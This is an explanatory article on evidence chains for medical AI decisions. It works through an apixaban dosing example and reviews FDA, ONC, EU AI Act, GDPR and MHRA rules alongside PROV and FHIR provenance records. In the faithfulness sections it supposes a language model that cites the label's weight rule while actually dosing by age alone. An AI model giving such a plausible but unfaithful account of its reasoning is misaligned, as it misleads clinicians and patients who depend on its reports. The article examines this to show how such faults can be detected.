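# Evidence chains for medical AI decisions: what they contain, how they are built and how they are checked

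## What an evidence chain is

Medical AI is software that turns data about a patient into something a clinician can act on, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a finding on a scan, or a recommended drug and dose. Much of it is clinical decision support, in which the software informs or advises and a clinician decides. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* (Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert, 2022) cites a count of 222 AI-based medical devices approved in the United States between 2015 and 2020. An Arabic news article, Khaberni's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب.. مساعدة أم أخطاء جديدة؟*, gives a second-hand US total of more than 1,600 by September 2026.

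An evidence chain is a record of the patient data, medical sources, steps and software versions said to have produced a particular AI output. Each element, together with its connection to the next, is a link. The chain matters because a clinician can check very little from the output alone. The definition uses "said to have produced" because a chain can be complete, well sourced and convincing even when the model reached its answer some other way.

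### The apixaban case

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Apixaban (brand name Eliquis) is a blood thinner that lowers the risk of stroke but raises the risk of bleeding, so a dose can be too low or too high. Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation is 82 years old, weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

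The dosing rule is in the April 2025 revision of the US drug label, which consists of the *Highlights of Prescribing Information* from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the full text that follows it. For most patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, the dose is 5 mg twice daily. It drops to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient has the first two, so the label dose is 2.5 mg twice daily.

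The rule is simple enough that the right answer is never in doubt, which makes faults in a chain easy to see. However, the label does not recommend apixaban for patients with prosthetic heart valves. Some drugs, including the antifungals ketoconazole and itraconazole, also raise the level of apixaban in the blood. The label says that a patient on 5 mg should take half the dose with these drugs, and a patient already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination. An antifungal prescription missing from the chart could therefore make the recommendation wrong even though all three numbers are correct.

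### Three kinds of system

How much of an evidence chain exists without extra work depends on the type of software. In rule-based systems, people write the conditions as code, so a program that applies the apixaban rule follows the same steps a reader would see in the written rule. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, call such systems "intrinsically auditable", since anyone can inspect the rules and reconstruct the path from input to recommendation. Predictive and image models learn from examples. A developer trains the model on many past patients or scans, which produces a large set of numbers that converts a new patient's data into a risk score, or a new scan into a marked region. Usually nothing in the model corresponds to a readable line such as "weight 60 kg or less". Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT,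 can read a chart, recommend a dose and write out reasons with references, but those reasons are further output from the same model. Alu and Oluwadare list invented content and unstable citations among the known risks. One partial remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first searches a library of documents and passes what it finds to the model. Alu and Oluwadare object that existing products of this type typically bring in the evidence after the reasoning is over.

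### The links, in order

The full chain for the apixaban patient has eight links. The clinical values and the label are those given above; the dates, software, gaps in the chart and clinician's action are invented for illustration.

| Link | In the apixaban case |
|---|---|
| Patient data, with value, time and origin | Age 82 (registration record); weight 58 kg (ward scale, 6 October, 07:40); creatinine 1.1 mg/dL (hospital laboratory, 5 October, 16:15); atrial fibrillation (cardiology letter, 12 March) |
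| Data missing or excluded | No current medicines list; no report on the heart valves; weight of 63 kg from January left out as too old |
| Model and software version | Dosing assistant 3.2, running a language model released on 1 September |
| Medical source, with edition | US apixaban label, revision of April 2025, section 2.1 |
| Intermediate findings | Age 80 or over: yes. Weight 60 kg or less: yes. Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more: no |
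| Inference to the output | Two of three conditions hold, so the dose is 2.5 mg twice daily |
| Uncertainty | Weight is only 2 kg under the threshold; an interacting drug remains possible |
| Clinician's action | Checked medicines and valve history with the patient, accepted the dose, 6 October, 10:05 |

The weight entries show why a value alone is not enough. The patient meets two conditions at 58 kg but would meet only one at the January weight of 63 kg, which would make the label dose 5 mg. The system made a judgement when it discarded the older figure, and a reviewer can question that judgement only if the chain lists what the system left out.

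Units need the same care. Many laboratories outside the United States report creatinine in micromoles per litre, where 1.1 mg/dL becomes about 97. Software that compares 97 with 1.5 will wrongly treat the kidney condition as met. The mistake would not change this patient's dose, because two conditions hold anyway, but an 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has the same creatinine would get half the proper dose.

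The most detailed template for recording the medical source comes from outside patient care. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test set for scoring models on exam-like tasks, in which every scoring criterion that makes a medical claim points to a versioned record. Where applicable, the record holds the issuing organisation, the title, year and version, the exact span of text, the target population, the unit and the threshold. It stores the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation as separate fields. These fields also fit a clinical chain well. Recording the version matters because sources change. The April 2025 revision of the apixaban label changed the section on interacting drugs, among other passages, so an undated citation of "the apixaban label" doesn't show which text the system had.

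The requirement to record software versions is older than language models. Curcin (2016), in *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research*, wanted users to be able to look up any action in a health data system and find the data sets, exact tool versions and people involved. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who or what changed it, and when.

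The last two links, uncertainty and the clinician's action, are easy to leave out. Decision2Care, the system in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), provides for both. It records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option, and the clinician can then approve, modify or reject the proposed order. Its evaluation used only past cases, so how clinicians would use the record in practice is unknown.

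### A term without a settled definition

"Evidence chain" has no settled legal or technical definition. The closest official entry is a forensic one in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. Following a 2015 government security glossary, it defines a chain of evidence as a process and record showing who obtained the evidence, where and when, who secured it and who had control of it. According to a note beside the entry, "chain of custody" already covers the idea. This sense fits the handling of a blood sample or a data file, but it doesn't cover whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. European policy on AI has mostly used other terms. Kiseleva and colleagues reviewed four EU policy documents, including the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and found a fairly consistent family of terms around transparency, such as explainability, traceability, auditability and record-keeping,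 but their list doesn't include "evidence chain".

Researchers use the phrase for AI, usually more narrowly than the eight links above. Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System*, simulate a cancer team with seven language-model agents, and each agent's opinion comes with an "evidence chain" that ties it to guidelines and published studies. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) presents a diagnostic system whose openness should let clinicians verify "the evidence chain" before they accept a conclusion. In the press, City News Service's *Chinese Experts Develop World's First AI System With Traceable Reasoning* (2026) credits DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases, with "a complete evidence chain for every diagnostic result". None of these uses clearly requires the developer to list missing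 data or the clinician's response.

### What a chain is not

A model card documents a whole model: its purpose, its training data, how well it performs and for whom. Chang Gung Memorial Hospital's *九大透明性指標* ("nine transparency indicators") is a Taiwanese list of this kind. It covers the developer's name, the intended patients and users, uses to avoid, the variables in the training data, external validation, performance figures and plans for upkeep. All of this information would be the same for the 82-year-old as for the next patient. An evidence chain can link to the model card through the software version, but it has to record what happened in one case.

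An audit log is closer to an evidence chain because it records individual events. It might show that the system opened the creatinine result at 10:02 and displayed a dose at 10:03, but not whether or how the result affected the dose. In practice, the two overlap. The log that Alu and Oluwadare propose has fields for the time, user, session, query, patient data accessed, retrieved documents and final output. It also has an "inference chain" field for the sentences and data points behind each claim. Their design is probably the closest published one to a full evidence chain, but they have not built a prototype, and their sample entry has no field for missing data, model version, uncertainty or what the clinician did.

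"Explanation" is the least precise of these terms. Kiseleva and colleagues write that lawyers and data scientists lack a shared taxonomy for it, and they treat explainability as one of several measures that serve transparency. A coloured overlay on an X-ray is an explanation, and so is a sentence saying that the patient is old and weighs little. An evidence chain has a stricter requirement, since every item in it should lead to something a reviewer can inspect.

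### Four questions to ask of any chain

**Integrity** means that the record has not been altered. If the patient later bleeds or has a stroke, somebody may have a motive to change the weight in the record, and a chain with integrity would expose the edit. An unaltered record can still be wrong, for example if a nurse typed 58 instead of 68.

**Do the sources support the claims?** A citation supports a claim if the cited text states or entails it. For example, the apixaban label also recommends 2.5 mg twice daily after hip or knee replacement, to prevent clots in the legs. That sentence is genuine and contains the right dose, but it doesn't support the recommendation for a patient with atrial fibrillation. The patient record is a source too, so a link in the chain that gives the weight as 58 kg needs a matching entry in the chart. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar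 distinction between case information, which establishes the patient's circumstances, and medical evidence, which supports the clinical judgement.

**Do the steps follow?** For a rule like this one the question has an exact answer. *MedGuideX* (2026) treats a guideline recommendation as a function from clinical variables to a prescribed output, in the form of a decision tree built from yes-or-no conditions. Put in those terms, with each bracket worth 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not, the apixaban rule gives 2.5 mg twice daily when

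$$\mathbf{1}[\text{age}\geq 80]+\mathbf{1}[\text{weight}\leq 60]+\mathbf{1}[\text{creatinine}\geq 1.5]\geq 2$$

and 5 mg twice daily otherwise. The patient's sum is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A chain that found all three conditions met would land on the same dose by a false step, and a reviewer who looked only at the dose would miss it. Plenty of medicine does not reduce to a formula of this kind, and there the question calls for clinical judgement.

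An evidence chain is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausible if it looks medically convincing to a reader, whatever the model did. For example, a language model might have learned from its training text to give 2.5 mg to every patient over 80. It recommends the right dose for an 82-year-old and, when asked for reasons, gives the label rule, the two conditions the patient meets (age and weight) and the correct citation. The record is intact, the source supports the claim and the steps follow, but the model did not use the patient's weight to choose the dose. If the next patient is 84, weighs 75 kg and has healthy kidneys, the model will again recommend 2.5 mg, when the correct dose is 5 mg.

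With rule-based software, there is little gap between the written steps and the actual computation, provided that the code produces the chain as it runs. With a language model, the gap is easy to overlook, and some published proposals do overlook it. Alu and Oluwadare write that a reviewer who replays their log would see exactly what information the AI saw "and how it combined those facts". The log could show what information the model received. It shows how the model combined the facts only if the written steps match the model's computation, and recording the steps does not establish that they do.

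Common quality measures have the same limit. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) scores a written chain of reasoning by how similar in meaning each step is to the next, and offers the result as traceable evidence for audit. This score measures how smoothly the text reads. It is a weak test even of whether the steps follow, because "58 kg is below 60 kg" and "58 kg is above 60 kg" are likely to score similarly, and it does not measure faithfulness at all. DeepRare has better evidence. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), ten rare-disease specialists reviewed 180 randomly sampled cases, with three raters per case, and gave its references a mean accuracy score of 95.4%. This is strong evidence that the references are accurate, but it does not show whether DeepRare would have named the same disease without them.

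Answering the fourth question requires changing or removing an input and checking whether the output changes. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* suggests removing results from the chart to find out which ones its agent relied on. In the apixaban case, one could raise the weight from 58 to 70 kg and leave everything else the same, which would make the label dose 5 mg. If the model still recommends 2.5 mg, the weight did not decide the original dose, even if the first chain listed it prominently.

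## What the law requires developers to disclose

None of the main disclosure rules in the United States or the European Union requires developers to run that weight test. Most call for a description of the tool's purpose, training data and test performance. Fewer rules cover individual outputs. The most detailed account of what a clinician should see beside a single recommendation is in US guidance on how software can stay outside medical device regulation, so it matters mainly to developers who want that exemption.

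### The US exemption for decision support

US law generally treats software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA regulates devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some decision support out of that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. The current text dates from 29 January 2026 and makes only a minor correction to the version of 6 January. Software is exempt if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

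1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

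The apixaban assistant's inputs do not make it a device. The FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information, and does the same for an ECG report on which a clinician has noted signs of atrial fibrillation. The assistant would be a device if it read the ECG itself. In one of the FDA's examples, analysing just five consecutive intervals between heartbeats from a portable monitor is enough to make software a device.

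A dosing assistant's output is harder to classify because it names one dose. The FDA uses "recommendations" to mean information and options for the clinician to weigh, and software that gives a specific treatment output fails the criterion. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements, even though the software is still legally a device.

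The FDA's examples of software that is not a device also include a product much like the apixaban assistant. It advises clinicians on using a prescription drug, consistently with the current version of the drug's FDA-approved label. An assistant still using the apixaban label from before April 2025 would not fit this example because that label is no longer current. The same assistant in an app for patients would not fit either, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals.

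### What the clinician should be able to review

The statute does not spell out how software enables independent review. The FDA recommends four disclosures:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and its intended patients
- the medical information it needs as input, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
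- relevant information about the individual patient, together with what is known and unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values

Only the information about the individual patient has to come with each output. Everything else on the list is the same for every patient, and the developer can put it in the labelling. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. It also wants sources identified, for example by naming a guideline and its date or version.

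For the apixaban patient, that would mean showing the patient's age (82) and weight (58 kg) alongside the label's thresholds, citing the April 2025 revision, and warning that the chart has no current medicines list and no report on the heart valves. The warning is probably the most useful part, because the clinician can use it to decide what to ask the patient. The four disclosures cover much of the eight-link chain, but they leave out the software version behind a particular output and the clinician's response, and they include no duty to keep the record afterwards.

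In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review criterion however much it displays, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency also notes that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, gets worse under time pressure. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to oversee the same software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Clinicians seldom have to choose a long-term apixaban dose within minutes, so the assistant would probably remain exempt.

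The FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. In one example that passes, the software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease by applying practice guidelines to the patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics. The clinician can see which guidelines the software implements, how the patient's data match the criteria for each option, and whether any expected input was missing.

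Mammography software that reads the patient's record, including the findings of the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options is an example that fails the disclosure requirements. Although its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and the labelling states the purpose, users and patient population, the clinician cannot tell which items from the record or the radiologist's report the software uses. The developer also withholds details about the independence of its development and validation data, such as how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, so the clinician cannot judge whether the results carry over to other patients. The output includes no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendation.

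In another example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails more narrowly. The clinician knows which patient information it considers, but the developer does not provide the full study reports, and the output does not identify the studies that best match the patient or show the warnings on the drug labels. The FDA describes a very similar product for cancer drugs that passes because it supplies all of this information. The depression software would be a device and the cancer software would not, even if both used the same ranking method.

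### An incentive, with gaps

A developer can still sell software that fails the independent-review criterion, but the software is then regulated as a device and may need FDA clearance or approval before marketing. The guidance is also non-binding. Its "should" statements are recommendations, and developers may use other approaches as long as the clinician can review the basis for the software's output. The incentive to make the four disclosures is that they give a developer a good case for staying outside device regulation. A developer who would rather keep the details private can accept regulation instead.

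The incentive applies to only part of the market. A model that analyses scans is a device because of its input, so its developer cannot qualify for the exemption by showing clinicians the basis for each finding. Other device rules may require disclosures from that developer, but the FDA wrote this guidance to explain which software counts as a device, and it does not set out those rules.

The FDA guidance also recommends no test of faithfulness, that is, whether the variables shown to the clinician are the ones that influenced the recommendation. The mammography example comes closest to addressing this, since the FDA faults the software there for hiding the variables that influenced its recommendation. A developer could therefore make all four disclosures for the language model that gives 2.5 mg to everyone over 80, and the clinician would carefully review a rule that the model never applied.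 The validation results might reveal the fault if the developer's test patients included enough people over 80 who need the full dose.

### Model cards in US health records

A second US route to disclosure was the certification of electronic health record software by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes the programme as voluntary, but providers must use certified products to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to the National Law Review. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

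ONC applied this leverage to AI in a 2024 rule known as HTI-1. From January 2025, developers of certified products that included a predictive tool, such as one that warns of sepsis, had to give users 31 items of information about it, called "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered the tool's developer and funder, its purpose and target patients, known risks, training data, test results, and plans for upkeep and monitoring. The rule also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

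The attributes amount to a model card, and they describe the tool, not its individual outputs. A hospital could use them to find out whether a dosing model was trained on data from patients over 80, but not to find out that the model had discarded this patient's January weight of 63 kg.

ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. Its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December, deletes the provisions on supporting source attributes, on letting users view and modify them, and on risk management. The deletions cover both predictive tools and "evidence-based" ones, which had their own source attributes. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and reduced the number of removals to 14 after public comment, but it still removed the model card requirement.

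### The dispute over removing them

In a letter to the health department opposing the change, the California Department of Justice (2026) lists the four reasons ONC gave in its proposal. ONC argued that clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and that the savings and benefits it had expected from transparency have not appeared. It also argued that oversight is inconsistent because other technology companies working in healthcare do not face the requirement, and that removing the requirement would promote innovation by reducing the burden on developers. ONC wrote that it knew of "no publicly available evidence" that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or edited an attribute. Nonalgorithmic reports that when ONC finalised the rule, it added that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

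The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026) applauded many of the proposed changes. But the association asked ONC to keep the existing decision support criterion, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospital and clinician commenters also objected that without standard disclosures, the work of vetting AI would shift to them, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports.

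In August 2022, California's attorney general opened an inquiry into the algorithms hospitals buy. Many hospitals said that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally did not know how vendors had built their models, and they reported that vendors often withheld important information as proprietary. The letter describing these responses also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of some 150 responses rated AI transparency as important.

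This evidence doesn't fully answer ONC's point. Hospitals can want information about AI tools without anyone opening the model cards, and members of a coalition devoted to health AI probably value transparency more than most. But ONC's point is also weaker than it sounds. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed removing it in December 2025, and a lack of public evidence doesn't show that the cards went unused. ONC was also looking mainly for use by clinicians. As some commenters argued, a hospital's procurement, governance and safety teams have the most reason to read a model card, and they might consult it once before buying and again when something goes wrong.

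ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap, because decision support that meets the four criteria is not regulated as a device. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule now sets the only federal minimum for such tools. That slightly overstates the loss, because a developer who claims the exemption must still enable clinicians to review the basis for recommendations. The disclosures that the FDA recommends for this purpose include the intended population, the training data and the validation results. They overlap heavily with the deleted attributes, although developers may choose other ways to qualify.

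Hospitals can also demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital system may well get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it has not committed to new transparency requirements.

Records of individual decisions can reveal what a model card would not. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. They come from a Medicare pilot in six states, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. These were coverage decisions, not diagnoses or doses, but the comparison was possible only because someone had kept both the AI's answer and the human one.

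### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that are high-risk in themselves, but medical AI more often qualifies through product law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. One of those laws, the Medical Device Regulation, places software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or above, where outside assessment is compulsory. The apixaban assistant would therefore be a high-risk system if a company sold it to European hospitals.

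Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the developer and the hospital monitor the system. The article doesn't specify which events a medical system must log. It gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

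Article 26 requires a hospital to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a drug that many patients take for life. If the 82-year-old has a serious bleed in the eighth month, the hospital may already have deleted the log of the original recommendation, unless national medical-records rules required it to keep the log longer.

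Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions covering the intended purpose, the accuracy, foreseeable risks and the input data the system needs. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. On a plain reading, "where applicable" means that a developer whose system offers no such information has little to describe, although the general duty of transparency remains.

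Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. An evidence chain would be an obvious way to help a clinician do this, but the article does not require one.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to giving patients a right to an evidence chain. It applies when a hospital or other user of a high-risk system bases a decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

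However, Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III. It excludes AI that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, such as the apixaban assistant. Annex III includes some health-related uses, including triage of emergency patients, health insurance pricing and decisions by public authorities on eligibility for healthcare services. A patient could therefore have a right under this article to an explanation of an AI-assisted triage decision, but not of an AI-assisted drug dose.

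None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would move devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in that section and would have to be introduced through device legislation. The European Parliament and the Council must still adopt the proposal. If they do, the provisions on logging, transparency and oversight would depend on what the Commission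 later writes into device law.

### Data protection law and the credit-score ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies and gives patients another way to obtain information. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, and it sets tighter limits when health data are involved. Article 15 entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

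These provisions don't cover most clinical decision support, because a clinician makes the decision. In the apixaban case, the clinician asked the patient about medicines and valve history before accepting the dose, so it is hard to call the decision solely automated. The provisions might apply if a clinician approved every suggested dose without looking at it. In 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. It is unclear whether a court would apply that reasoning to a hospital.

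In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court clarified what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

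The words "actually applied" bring this ruling closer to requiring faithful explanations than anything in the AI Act or the FDA guidance. Suppose a hospital let software set apixaban doses with no clinician involved, and the 82-year-old asked for an explanation. The hospital might answer that at 61 kg the dose would have been 5 mg. That is true if the software applies the drug label, but false if it uses the model that gives 2.5 mg to everyone over 80. An intervention test can refute an explanation of this form, since anyone with access to the software can change the weight to 61 kg and see whether the dose becomes 5 mg.

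The ruling sets a standard for the explanation but does not require the test, and it leaves authorities and courts to decide how to verify the explanation. The case also concerned credit, where companies often automate the whole decision, so the ruling probably applies directly to few medical decisions as long as clinicians sign the prescriptions.

### The UK's explainability workshop

Britain has not passed an equivalent of the AI Act. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been exploring the subject through the AI Airlock, a programme in which regulators and developers study real products together. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes an online workshop held on 18 March 2025 with participants from the health service, government, industry and universities. The agency says the report is not formal policy.

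The participants examined OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts data from the patient's record and another matches the patient to treatments, using both language models and hand-written extraction rules. The system's medical sources include national guidelines, clinical trials and lists of approved drugs. Breakout groups discussed three ways of explaining OncoFlow's output.

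An explainability statement describes in plain terms how the system reaches decisions. Like a model card, it covers the system as a whole. Participants found that current statements often include too little about how users will interpret the information, and suggested that the MHRA endorse a standard template.

"Model reasoning", a flowchart for each case from the patient's data to the recommendation, comes closer to an evidence chain. Participants expected clinicians to find it slow to review at first and easier with practice, and they favoured a summary that users could expand for detail. They agreed that the reasoning must make gaps in the data sources clear. The FDA also insists on this in its guidance. Participants also worried about information missing from the record. A system that reads only the chart can miss a patient's social circumstances or preferences, which a clinician who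 knows the patient would consider.

The third approach was quantitative. SHAP, for example, scores how much each input contributed to an output. In the OncoFlow case, a SHAP chart showed how changes in the wording of clinical reports affected the information the AI extracted. Participants doubted that the factors a statistical method picks out would match clinical reasoning. They also observed that SHAP and a related technique, LIME, rely on underlying models that also need explaining.

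The MHRA raised a similar doubt based on its earlier work, which had found that explanation methods often add another layer to interpret instead of opening the "black box". The remedies that participants proposed would not show whether an explanation is faithful. One was to compare several methods for agreement, but methods with a shared weakness can agree on a wrong answer. Another was to check explanations against what experienced clinicians find plausible, but that would let through plausible but false explanations, such as the apixaban model's explanation of itself.

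The workshop produced opinions and recommendations. It did not measure whether any of the three approaches matched what OncoFlow computed or helped clinicians catch its errors. It is useful as an early sign of what a regulator might ask for. The flowchart deserves the most caution wherever a language model, rather than a hand-written rule, produced the step.

The table compares these regimes. "Per model" information is the same for every patient, and "per output" information is about one recommendation or decision.

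| Regime | Per model | Per output | Proof of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance (recommended, to qualify for the exemption) | Purpose, users, patients, required inputs, development and validation | Relevant patient data, missing or unexpected values, how the logic applied to the patient | None |
| HTI-1 (until 28 December 2026) | 31 source attributes for predictive tools, plus risk management | Nothing through the source attributes | None |
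| HTI-5 (from 28 December 2026) | No source attributes | No source attributes | None |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 (medical devices from 2 August 2028) | Instructions for use, with accuracy, risks and limits; design for human oversight | Automatic event logs, normally kept for at least six months; no set content for medical systems | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 (from 2 December 2027; Annex III uses only) | Nothing | On request, the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | None |
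| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22, with C-203/22 (solely automated decisions) | Nothing separate from the individual request | On request, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data | No test required, though a false explanation falls short of the standard |
| MHRA workshop (suggestions, not policy) | Explainability statement | Reasoning steps, with gaps in the data made clear | None; participants proposed checks of agreement and plausibility |

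## Recording the data, versions and events behind an output

The EU's logging duty leaves developers of medical AI to decide which events to record. They can use a general format for the history of a piece of data, which has existed for more than a decade, and health-record software has fields that can hold that history. Developers can record much of the factual part of an evidence chain (the data, source editions, software versions and times) by filling in those fields while the system runs. Curcin notes that people can reconstruct provenance later from separate logs, but the result deserves less confidence.

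### Entities, activities and agents

The general format is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A PROV record is a graph in which labelled arrows join entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data or an object in one fixed state, such as a recorded weight of 58 kg. An activity is something that produces or uses entities, such as weighing a patient. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

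In a simplified version of PROV's notation, the weight in the apixaban case and the dose that followed look like this:

```
used(weighing, ward_scale)
wasAssociatedWith(weighing, ward_nurse)
wasGeneratedBy(weight_58kg, weighing, 07:40)

used(dosing_run, weight_58kg, 10:02)
used(dosing_run, apixaban_label_April_2025, 10:02)
wasAssociatedWith(dosing_run, dosing_assistant_3.2)
wasGeneratedBy(dose_2.5mg, dosing_run, 10:03)
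```

A reviewer can follow the arrows back from the dose to the run that produced it, then to the weight, and then to the nurse and the scale.

Because an entity has a fixed state, if the nurse later corrects 58 kg to 68 kg, the corrected weight becomes a new entity, and the old one stays in the graph with its arrows intact. A hospital's system can keep its own internal format as long as it can import and export PROV, as Curcin, Fairweather and colleagues (2017) explain in *Templates as a method for implementing data provenance in decision support systems*.

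PROV is less convenient for data the system left out, because it has no standard arrow for "considered and rejected". To include the January weight of 63 kg that the assistant discarded, a developer can record the selection as its own activity, which used both weights and generated a "current weight" of 58 kg. Without that step, the older weight doesn't appear.

### The same record in a hospital system

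Many hospital systems exchange patient data in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which the standards organisation HL7 publishes. FHIR divides data into units called resources. A patient's weight, for example, would be an Observation resource with a value, a unit and a time. A Provenance resource, which HL7 modelled on PROV, describes how another resource came to exist. An AuditEvent resource records an event on the system, such as a login or a program opening a laboratory result.

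Suppose the nurse typed in the weight at 07:52, twelve minutes after taking it. The main Provenance fields would then contain:

| Field | For the weight | For the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Target (the data described) | Weight of 58 kg, version 1 | Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily |
| Occurred | 6 October, 07:40 | 6 October, 10:03 |
| Recorded | 6 October, 07:52 | 6 October, 10:05 |
| Agent | Ward nurse | Dosing assistant 3.2 as author; clinician as verifier |
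| Entity (what went in) | Ward scale | Weight, version 1; age; creatinine; label of April 2025; text sent to the model |

The time an event happened and the time it was recorded serve different purposes. If the nurse had typed in the weight at 10:30, the assistant could not have read it from the chart at 10:02, and the "recorded" field would reveal the contradiction. HL7's sample record, *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results*, also separates the two times, with an event at 12:00 and an entry at 12:05.

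AuditEvents record reads as well as writes, so they can be used to check the Provenance resource. If they show that the assistant opened both weights but the Provenance resource lists only one, a reviewer knows to ask what happened to the other.

HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains how to use these resources for AI. It starts with a label, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), on data that AI produced or changed. The label helps because a Provenance resource points to the data it describes, but the data need not point back, so someone who receives the dose may not know that a history exists. *ai use transparency in healthcare* (2025), a blog post about the guide, treats the label as a cue to search for that history and gives embedding the Provenance resource inside the data as another option.

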